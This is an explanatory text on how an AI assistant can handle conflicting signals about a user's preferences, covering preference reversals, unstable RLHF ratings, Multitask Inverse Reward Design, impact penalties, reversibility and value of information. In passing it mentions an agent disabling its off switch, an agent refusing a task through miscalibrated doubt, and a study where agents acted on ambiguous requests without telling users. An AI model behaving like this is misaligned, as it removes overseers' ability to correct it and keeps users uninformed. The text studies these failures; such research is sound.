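Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete ranking of their options. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant (recounted in Ghafouri, Choi et al., *Position*, 2026). An earlier experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found *preference reversals*, in which people choose option A over option B but give B the higher value when asked for a number.

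Suppose Alice picks flight A over flight B, but says she would pay up to $200 for A and $250 for B. Her choice implies that A is worth more to her, but her prices imply that B is. No reward function that gives each flight a single value can fit both answers, so considering more candidate functions won't help. Random slips could explain an occasional reversal. But if most reversals went the same way, slips that are equally likely in both directions couldn't explain the pattern, and the form of the question would be the likelier cause.

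Wording can have a similar effect. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two statements are equivalent.

A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training an AI system on it can be defensible. Whether it is defensible depends on why the person chooses differently in the other 25%. If Alice picks whichever flight is at the top of the screen, and A is at the top three times out of four, the assistant will learn about the screen layout rather than her preference between the flights.

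An experiment with language models seems at first to show a very large effect of this kind. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on answers written by a model called Alpaca-7B. In one task, people rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they compared two answers and could call them equal. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s were a tie, and checked whether the results matched. They did the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. Their introduction says that ratings and rankings disagreed in 58% of human comparisons and 59.4% of the model's. Their detailed results give these figures the other way round:

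| Ratings compared with rankings | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. If someone gives two answers a 6 and then prefers one of them in a direct comparison, they haven't contradicted themselves, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record a slight preference. Only the cases where someone rates one answer higher but picks the other in a direct comparison resemble preference reversals, and these make up about one in seven of the human comparisons.

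Even those may not show that anyone changed their mind. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and rankings independently, and their mention of "the annotators responsible for rankings" suggests that different people gave each kind. They also compared one person's rankings with the majority of three other people and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The comparison is rough because the first figure compares one person with a majority, but ordinary disagreement between people could account for all of the mismatch between human ratings and rankings.

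The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo are better evidence that format has an effect, because the same model gave both kinds of feedback. But Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, so some of its ties reflect the order of the answers rather than their quality.

The format people used to judge answers also affected whether one AI system looked clearly better than another or about the same. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people ranked the picks against a reference model's answers, the rankings-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings-trained model and 5.0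 for the ratings-trained model.

An assistant that suspects a constructed preference should therefore be wary of asking again in another format, which may only produce a third answer. It can instead show Alice the choice and the prices together and ask her to decide, since some people revise contradictory choices once they see them side by side.

### No preference, and randomness on purpose

Sometimes people have no opinion to measure. Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that offering a "don't know" option changes survey results dramatically.

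People who have no preference are hard to distinguish from people who have one and make mistakes. In the repeated conjoint surveys by Clayton and colleagues, 77% of people gave the same answer twice. Perhaps everyone had a preference and each answer had a 13% chance of being wrong. Or perhaps 54% of people never made a mistake and the other 46% answered at random. Half of that 46% would give the same answer twice by chance, which again makes 77% in total.

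Asking a third time doesn't help. If three yes-or-no answers aren't all the same, exactly two of the three possible pairs differ, so the rate at which pairs match already determines how often all three do. Under both explanations, about 65% of people would give three matching answers. The explanations come apart only with more repetitions:

| Times asked | All answers match if everyone errs 13% of the time | All answers match if 46% answer at random |
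|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 57% | 60% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |

These figures hold only if each answer is independent of the last, which becomes less plausible each time the question is repeated. A survey researcher might be able to ask a question ten times, but an assistant that asked Alice ten times whether she wanted an aisle seat would soon lose her as a user.

If a user has no preference, asking her even once can do harm. If she is offered two equally good aisle seats, she will probably pick one, say in row 14, and the assistant may then assume she cares about sitting in that row.

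People can also randomise on purpose. Suppose Alice has a sister in each of two cities and tosses a coin every spring to decide whom to visit. Her bookings will be split about evenly. The formula used in most reward learning can fit this split either with indifference between the cities or with a very low rationality parameter. If Alice were indifferent, it would be fine to send her to the same sister every year, but she tosses the coin to avoid that. She wants a fair procedure, and a reward function that scores one trip at a time can't represent it.

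Some apparent errors in surveys may have a similar explanation. When Jenke and King told people that Candidate A was probably better, many still split their four votes between the candidates, presumably knowingly and perhaps to hedge. A researcher can test for deliberate randomness by asking the same question several times in a row and telling people that it is the same question. If the answers still vary, forgetfulness is a poor explanation. The researcher can also offer to let a coin toss decide the answer. Someone who accepts, especially at a small cost, probably wants the randomness.

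### Unstable ratings in AI training data

These problems also affect how developers build language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce replies that people rate highly. Ghafouri and colleagues, in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argue that many of these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. They want researchers to check this before deciding how to combine the ratings. In their notation, a person's hidden preference can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that the person doesn't have one. They sort answers into four categories, and they applied these to 44 cases in which someone had given very different scores to the same reply:

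| Category | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that the person assembled on the spot | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measurement, such as a misread task | 4 | Fix the question or screen the raters |
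| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | 1 | Use it for training |

One proposal uses four tests of consistency. The temporal test repeats an item later, the framing test changes its wording, the order test changes the order of the options, and the cross-item test checks whether answers to different questions about the same value fit together. Under this proposal, scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale generally count as consistent. None of the tests can detect when a person consistently interprets a question in an unexpected way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test while rating different things.

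Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset and in *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

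Both figures include differences with a good explanation. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involve the same reply to the same prompt. In nearly all the others, the person scored two replies that were not identical, so the different scores may reflect a real difference between the replies. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each original prompt at 11 levels of harm, so similar prompts may deserve different scores. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent and expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in each of the other four. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the direction they expected.

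The three equivalent pairs are a cleaner test. In 16.7% of those cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as constructed preferences, but the evidence differs between pairs. The average score for the reactor prompts fell from 79.6 to 64.7 after the rewording, so either the wording swayed people or they saw a real difference between the requests. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average (48.2 and 49.3), but 22.2% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, a pattern that individual noise would also produce.

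#### The median of 56.4%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, compared with 19.9% of pairs overall. These figures are hard to reconcile but could both be correct, because the overall rate counts every pair equally, while the median counts every person equally. For example, if ten people have one pair each, six of which are inconsistent, and an eleventh person has 90 pairs, 14 of which are inconsistent, the overall rate is 20% and the median is 100%.

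More likely, the set of pairs changed. According to the paper's appendix, a wider pool contained 43,933 PRISM pairs from 1,396 annotators, and 54.9% of those pairs were inconsistent. A median of 56.4% fits that pool well. The appendix also reports that earlier drafts found at least one inconsistency in only 26.55% of PRISM annotators. If that figure refers to the smaller pool of 683 pairs, more than half of its annotators had no inconsistent pairs, so the median would be zero. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explicitly state which pool they used.

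Judging by its size, the wider pool may consist mainly of pairs of different replies to the same message. PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their opening message, which gives up to six pairs per conversation. With 8,011 conversations among 1,396 people, that is at most about 34 pairs per person, close to the wider pool's average of about 31. If the pool does consist mainly of such pairs, the 56.4% mostly shows that people like some replies better than others.

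#### The 44 repeated cases

The classification of the 44 cases avoids this problem because the prompt, reply and model were the same within each case. One person scored an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because no plausible preference could explain it. Another case involved scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

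The researchers report that the type of content strongly predicted the category. All 18 cases about generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. But they had considered the type of content, and whether a preference was plausible, when assigning the categories, so the pattern largely reflects how they classified the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

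Many of these people probably saw the identical replies together, because after the opening message, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model in each turn. If so, a change of mind over time is an unlikely explanation. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a slider that the participant never moved.

The 44 cases also cannot show how common such instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for gaps of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had examined a different set of 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies, usually from two related models. Most people gave both replies nearly the same score, with a median gap of one point and a mean of 5.8.

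#### The 18.6% of changed classifications

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix shows a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two percentages add up to about 18.6%, but only the 11.3% corresponds to removing the inconsistent annotators.

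The measure of inconsistency used in this analysis is also open to question. For each annotator, it divides the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of their ratings, without using repeated items. Suppose a theme has five prompts that range from mild to severe. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance, while someone who rates them all 90 has none. The first person would count as less consistent, but may be paying more attention.

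Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful look consistent by this measure.

#### Objections and replies

One objection to the paper is that better statistical models could absorb the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model would blur the difference between an answer that contains no information and one that is informative only under a particular wording. That is a good reason to keep the categories separate, even if the evidence for a lenient bias is weak. Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets. They correctly reply that systematic errors don't, but they leave open whether filtering the ratings would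 produce a better model.

They have a weaker answer to the suggestion that people weren't paying attention. They say that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. But people may pay less attention to some content, and a slider left unmoved through inattention can look the same as a non-attitude.

They propose repeating 5% of items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They accept that human ratings may become less important as developers find other ways to train models, but expect them to remain important for safety and personalisation. They also accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect finished models.

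### From cause to response

Alice's assistant can identify some causes from data it already has. If it records the date and purpose of each trip, it can see whether her choices have changed or differ between work trips and holidays. To detect a constructed preference, it has to vary the wording or format of its questions, because ordinary bookings don't show how she would have answered a different question.

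Other causes can produce the same data. An even split between two options could mean that Alice doesn't care, isn't paying attention or is deciding by coin toss. Even if the data show that she accepts upgrades at night and regrets them in the morning, they don't establish which preference the assistant should follow.

When it is unclear why the signals conflict, the assistant should consider the stakes in choosing which explanation to act on. If it wrongly decides that Alice has no preference between two seats, she loses little. If it makes the same mistake about whether she is willing to fly overnight before a job interview, it ignores a preference that one question could have revealed.

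| Cause | Can data alone identify it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Only with many repeated observations | Measure again |
| Different contexts | Yes, if the assistant records the context | Ask about context if it's missing |
| Changed preference | Partly: data can show a change but not the reason for it | Ask about context: what has changed, and will it last? |
| Competing preferences | Partly: data can show the pattern but not which preference should win | Ask for a decision, away from the moment of temptation |
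| Constructed preference | Only if the assistant varies the question | Ask for a decision, with the options and their consequences in view |
| No preference | No: carelessness and deliberate randomness can look the same | Do not ask; choose a reasonable default |
| Deliberate randomness | No, unless the person knows that the question is the same each time | Ask once for a decision about the procedure, then follow it |

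## What a system can do before the conflict is resolved

Alice may be asleep or slow to reply, and her assistant may not know why her signals conflict. In the meantime, it has to decide what to believe about her and which steps it can safely take.

### How combining the signals can hide the conflict

Multiplying the likelihoods of two conflicting signals can make the assistant confident of a weight that neither supports, as the earlier example with three possible weights showed. Precise signals make this worse. Suppose Alice's bookings put *w*, her weight on time, at *x*₁ = 0.1 and her statement puts it at *x*₂ = 0.9, and the assistant's human models give each estimate a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the assistant had no prior view about *w*, multiplying the likelihoods gives a new normal distribution with

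$$\text{mean} = \frac{x_1/s_1^2 + x_2/s_2^2}{1/s_1^2 + 1/s_2^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/s_1^2 + 1/s_2^2}$$

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.035. The formula for the variance doesn't include the estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the assistant would be equally confident if they had been 0.49 and 0.51.

The $2 flight is best across nearly all of this distribution, so the assistant is 98% sure that it should book that flight, although it isn't the best flight according to either signal. The assistant calculates that learning Alice's true weight would reduce her expected loss by only 0.002, so it has almost no reason to ask her.

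If the assistant had to book immediately, the $2 flight would be a reasonable choice. When *w* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, that flight has the lowest expected loss of the four (3.5), and its worst loss is 4.7, compared with 8.2 for the $1 or $9 flight. The assistant's mistake is its confidence, which stops it from waiting or asking when it could. Compromises also aren't always reasonable. If one signal points to a Friday flight and the other to a Sunday flight, a Saturday flight may be wrong on both readings.

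### What the range of candidates should include

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to fall back on a wider range of reward functions when its signals conflict. They propose four properties (desiderata) that this range should have for an agent that tries to earn reward now, can learn more about what the person wants, and protects its *option value*, the worth of keeping actions available until more is known.

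As noted earlier, the range should include every mixture of the individual weights and every trade-off in between. In the flight example, both mixtures weight dollars and hours equally, so both favour the $2 flight. The trade-offs in between matter because an assistant that had ruled out the $6 flight could not learn that Alice wanted it.

The range should also stay informative where the signals agree. In the strong version, if both reward functions lead to an aisle seat, every candidate must also lead to an aisle seat, even if the two reward functions disagree about the fare. The medium version applies only when the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only when all the mixtures also lead to that behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the strong version especially useful because real signals rarely agree on everything.

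Finally, the range should be balanced, so that candidates drawn from it lead about equally often to the behaviour each signal indicates. If 95% of them led to the $9 flight, the assistant would do little to keep the $1 fare available.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers tend to test a reward function in a few environments and adjust it until the system behaves well there, so the function is good evidence about the right behaviour in those environments and weaker evidence about it elsewhere.

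MIRD starts from two reward functions and generates each candidate in three steps:

1. Draw a random proportion *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of attempts at the task. Each attempt follows the first reward function with probability *b* and the second otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that would produce the same average features as the whole set.

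Repeating the steps with new values of *b* produces the range. In the flight example, the average cost and duration for a candidate are

$$(\text{dollars}, \text{hours}) = b\,(9, 1) + (1-b)\,(1, 9)$$

If both reward functions lead to the same value of some feature, averaging leaves that value unchanged, so MIRD has the strong version of the informativeness property.

The averaging also guarantees that no candidate does worse than the worse of the two inputs. This follows from Krasheninnikov and colleagues' assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, which makes the true reward from following a candidate the same average of the true rewards from following the two inputs. Suppose Alice's true *w* is 0.9. Following her statement leads to a loss of 1.8 and following her bookings leads to a loss of 8.2, so a candidate with *b* = 0.5 has an expected loss of 5.0, and no candidate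 can do worse than 8.2.

This guarantee offers little protection if both inputs are bad. It also applies only to the environment in which the method simulated the attempts, and the flights show why. An even mixture averages $5 and 5 hours, while the $2 flight also takes 5 hours. Any reward function that penalises both money and time would rank at least one of the two middle flights above one of the extremes. To reproduce the mixture, step 3 has to return a function that *rewards* spending money and taking longer. With only the original four flights on sale, this function does no more harm than a coin toss between Alice's two signals. But if a $20 flight that took 20 hours came on sale, the function would rank it first.

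MIRD's candidates also lead almost entirely to the two extremes, the $1 and $9 flights, and leave out the $2 compromise. If Alice's true *w* is 0.5, the $2 flight has a loss of 3.5, while the other two each have a loss of 5.0. A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") addresses this by letting the simulated attempts follow any mixture of the individual weights. Two of the four resulting functions favour the $2 flight. But the number of functions doubles with every feature on which the inputs differ, so 20 such features would produce more than a million.

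Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods:

| Method | Informative where signals agree | Includes every mixture of weights | Includes every trade-off | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | Medium | No | No | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted averages of the two | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
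| Weighted averages of all the mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| The mixtures alone, equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the methods combines the strong version of informativeness with every mixture of weights. "Includes" is also a weak requirement, since any probability above zero meets it. The normal distribution in the flight example includes *w* = 0.1, even though that value is 11 standard deviations from the mean.

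### Pausing before an option disappears

A wider range helps only if the assistant's actions take it into account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt *attainable utility preservation*, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed in *Conservative Agency* (2019) for agents whose reward function may be wrong. The method penalizes the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. These other goals can be random. In small grid worlds, as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, because damage such as a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve.

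Krasheninnikov and colleagues replace the random goals with the candidate reward functions. Let *Q<sub>r</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward that the agent can expect under reward function *r* if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

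and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$$

Here *Q* is the expected reward given everything the agent believes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each candidate, the agent calculates how much attainable reward the action would destroy, then averages over the candidates.

Suppose Alice's assistant considers only *w* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.9, thinks them equally likely, and can book only non-refundable tickets. If it waits, all four flights stay on sale. With λ = 1, the rule gives:

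| Action | Expected loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.5 | 0 | **3.5** |
| Book the $1 flight | 5.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Book the $2 flight | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Book the $6 flight | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Book the $9 flight | 5.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

Waiting has an expected loss of 3.5 because the assistant can still book the $2 flight later. Booking that flight now has the same expected loss but also gives up 2.9 if *w* is 0.9 and 0.5 if *w* is 0.1, for an average penalty of 1.7. The assistant therefore waits. If it had multiplied the likelihoods and believed that *w* was 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035, the penalty for the $2 flight would have been only 0.002, and even a slight loss from delay would have led it to book. The rule can protect only options that the assistant thinks Alice might want.

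Krasheninnikov and colleagues made two other changes to the original method. Turner and colleagues build the penalty into the reward that the agent uses to plan, so the agent may avoid a useful plan because one late step has a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. The agent can then start the plan, stop before the damaging step and find out more.

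They also penalise only losses, whereas Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well. People don't usually mind an agent becoming better at what they want, but an agent that disables its off switch also becomes better able to pursue most goals, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. This matters much more for a system that could prevent people from correcting it than for an assistant that can only book flights.

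### The kitchen tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid world where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. In the main example, one reward function values only cake and the other only toast. The agent should make dough, which it needs for either, and then stop.

A simplified calculation shows why the agent stops. Suppose there is enough flour for one dish, each reward function is equally likely to be right, and the preferred dish is worth 1. As in the original tests, each step of delay reduces later rewards by 2%. Making dough brings both dishes closer and rules out only pasta, which neither reward function values. Once the dough is ready, baking a cake has an expected reward of 0.5, and waiting one step reduces this to 0.49. But baking a cake also removes the 0.98 the agent could still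 have received if the person wanted toast. The penalty is half of that, 0.49, because the two reward functions are equally likely. With λ = 1, baking scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49. The agent would bake immediately only if λ were below about 0.02.

The agent is less likely to stop when the two reward functions use different scales. If cake is worth only 0.01 under its reward function and toast is still worth 1, making toast destroys very little value, and at λ = 1 the simplified agent makes toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by varying the value of cake from 0.01 to 0.7 and λ from 0.01 to 5. When they added the reward functions together, the agent always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the most robust, presumably because they start from the behaviour that each function produces and so depend less on the size of the rewards. MIRD did better than MIRD-IF because two of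 the four mixtures lead to toast and only one leads to cake.

In both versions, the agent sometimes did nothing and never made the dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace this failure to the inference step. If all the simulated attempts happen to make toast, the inferred function may assign a negative reward to cake and dough instead of zero. This shouldn't be rare. The researchers drew *b* from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so with ten attempts per candidate, about 18% of candidates would come from attempts that all made toast.

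The normal distribution failed in a different test, where both reward functions favoured cake. One gave it a value of 1 and the other about 0.1, and the resulting distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That implied a 22% chance that the person disliked cake, and the agent refused to bake one. In the flight example, the same method was far too confident about conflicting signals. Both failures occur because the spread depends on the noise the designer assumes rather than on how well the signals agree.

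The desirable properties conflict when both reward functions also give pasta a value of 1 and the dish they each rank highest a value of 3. Neither would lead the agent to make pasta. But if both are wrong about the best dish, pasta could be what the person wants, and the agent should keep the flour. An agent using MIRD makes the dough, while one using MIRD-IF keeps the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each result as a success under one property and a failure under the other. Which is better depends on the probability that both reward functions are wrong, and neither method estimates that.

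They recommend MIRD when the agent has to act on the result, and MIRD-IF when it's more important to keep the true reward function among the candidates. They find that the mixtures alone work well if the only aim is to preserve options. The evidence is thin. It comes from one toy kitchen with two input reward functions, and the agent knew exactly how the kitchen worked. In a realistic environment, running inverse reinforcement learning for every candidate could take too much compute. They also didn't test what happens after the agent stops, since the experiment included no human to answer questions. No published follow-up seems to have tested MIRD in a larger environment.

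### When waiting does harm

The pausing rule measures every action against doing nothing, so doing nothing never has a penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this is reasonable for a cleaning robot but could be disastrous for a system driving a car on a motorway.

Waiting can also remove options in more ordinary settings. Suppose every fare except the $9 one will sell out tonight. If the assistant waits, Alice will have to take the $9 flight whatever she answers, for an expected loss of 5.0. Booking the $2 flight now would reduce the expected loss to 3.5. But the rule penalises the $2 flight for what Alice loses if *w* is 0.9, without crediting it for the larger amount she saves if *w* is 0.1. With λ = 1, the assistant books the $6 flight, which has an expected loss of 4.0. With λ above about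 3.3, it books nothing, and the cheaper fares sell out.

The comparison with doing nothing came from research on side effects, where its purpose is clearer. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and that an agent shouldn't count outcomes it didn't cause as its own side effects. Otherwise it might interfere with events that don't concern it. But Alice asked her assistant to book a flight, so it is responsible if the fare expires.

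Lindner and colleagues describe another problem in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Almost anything the agent does leads to a very different future from doing nothing. A high λ therefore keeps the agent from ever acting, while a λ low enough to let it act may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Designers could replace inaction with a default that experts know to be safe, but Lindner and colleagues say this takes time and isn't always possible.

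A more principled approach is to judge each option, including waiting, by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that will learn the true reward function at some unknown later time. They prove that its best policy balances the average reward it earns before it finds out against its ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be true. If the agent will never find out, its best policy is to maximise average reward. In the example with expiring fares, an assistant following this approach would compare an expected loss of 5.0 after waiting with 3.5 after booking, and book the $2 flight.

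The same reasoning shows how long to wait when fares are stable but delay is costly. Suppose each hour of waiting costs Alice *c*, in the same units as her loss, and there is a probability *p* that she answers in any given hour. The expected wait is 1/*p* hours, after which the assistant can book the right flight for a loss of 1.8. Waiting is better than booking the $2 flight now if

$$1.8 + \frac{c}{p} < 3.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 1.7\,p$$

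If she has a 50% chance of answering each hour, waiting makes sense as long as the loss from each hour's delay is less than 0.85. If the chance is 5%, the limit drops to 0.085.

This also gives designers a way to think about λ, which they otherwise have to choose by trial and error. In one version of the formula by Turner and colleagues, the weight on lost options is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of learning the truth at each step. The weight is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 0.11 when *p* is 10%. Their formula corresponds only loosely to the pausing rule, but it suggests that an assistant should be less willing to wait for someone who rarely replies.

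Their experiments give mixed support for caution. They compared an ordinary agent with a cautious one, trained using attainable utility preservation, in two grid worlds, and scored each as if it learned its true goal at step 10 of 20. In the world where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, the cautious agent scored higher for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the world where it could bump into a passing person, it scored higher for only 49%, and Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the results differ. But when the true goal penalised the side effect, the cautious agent gained 472 points in one world and 495 in the other, and when they reversed that goal, it lost only 2 and 20.

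The theory assumes that the agent can't influence when the answer arrives. Alice's assistant can send her a question, which makes an answer more likely but takes up her time.

Other researchers have studied agents that help while still unsure of the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that most earlier work considered only a few possible reward functions. It tests a much larger problem, in which an assistant with more than 20,000 possible actions helps a simulated person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. But the assistant can remove a misplaced block and recover the lost reward, so the test provides little evidence about actions that can't be undone.

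*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the influence a person's actions have on what happens, without working out what the person wants. The approach scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. For Alice, it might mean placing free holds on several fares so that she can choose among them later. This works well when the conflict is about which option she wants, but it leaves the whole decision to her.

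### Steps that the assistant can undo

All these rules require the assistant to know which actions close off options. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which it can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which it may not be able to undo. Looking up fares changes nothing, while a non-refundable booking may be impossible to reverse at an acceptable cost. Many actions fall in between, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, so the system described in *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility by degree and works out how to undo an action before anyone approves it.

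The order of steps matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that it can rebook before it cancels anything, since checking takes almost no effort and the old seat may be impossible to get back.

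Developers can also require approval for certain kinds of action without estimating what each one would destroy. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that notices a company is overspending on software. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels any subscriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files without permission by default but has to ask before it changes code or systems. Such a rule still works when the assistant is wrongly confident, as it was after multiplying Alice's signals. But it also interrupts people when there is no conflict to resolve, although they can reduce the interruptions by granting lasting permissions.

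Reversible actions preserve options only if the person finds out in time to reverse them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which a request could match more than one item. In one version, four of 13 AI agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about it in at most half of those cases. If Alice's assistant books a refundable flight and doesn't mention that her signals conflicted, she may not look at the alternatives until the refund period has ended.

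## When a question is worth asking

If Alice's assistant can reach her before the fares change, it can ask whether time or money matters more on this trip. Her answer helps only if it could lead the assistant to book a different flight. The *value of information* is how much hearing the answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome. The assistant should ask when this value exceeds the *query cost*, which is the time and attention the question takes and the delay it causes.

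The idea comes from decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to office software that had to decide whether to act for its user, ask first or do nothing.

### The calculation

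Suppose the assistant thinks that *w*, Alice's weight on time, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If it has to book now, it should take the $2 flight, which has the lowest expected loss (3.5). If it asks first and Alice's answer is always right, it will book either the $1 flight or the $9 flight, with a loss of 1.8 in both cases. Asking reduces the expected loss by 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7, so the assistant should ask if being asked adds less than that to Alice's loss.

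In general, let *b* be the assistant's current belief about *w*, and let *b<sub>y</sub>* be its belief after hearing answer *y*. If *L*(*a*, *w*) is the loss from flight *a*, then the value of question *q* is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{b}[L(a,w)] - \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}_{b_y}[L(a,w)]$$

The first term is the expected loss from booking now. The second is the average loss over the possible answers, assuming the assistant books the best flight after each one.

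People don't always answer correctly. If Alice has an 80% chance of answering correctly, the assistant's belief that *w* is 0.9 rises from 50% to 80% when she says "time". The table shows the expected loss from each flight before and after she answers.

| Flight | Before asking | After "time" | After "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 h | 5.0 | 6.92 | 3.08 |
| $2, 5 h | **3.5** | 4.22 | **2.78** |
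| $6, 2 h | 4.0 | **3.04** | 4.96 |
| $9, 1 h | 5.0 | 3.08 | 6.92 |

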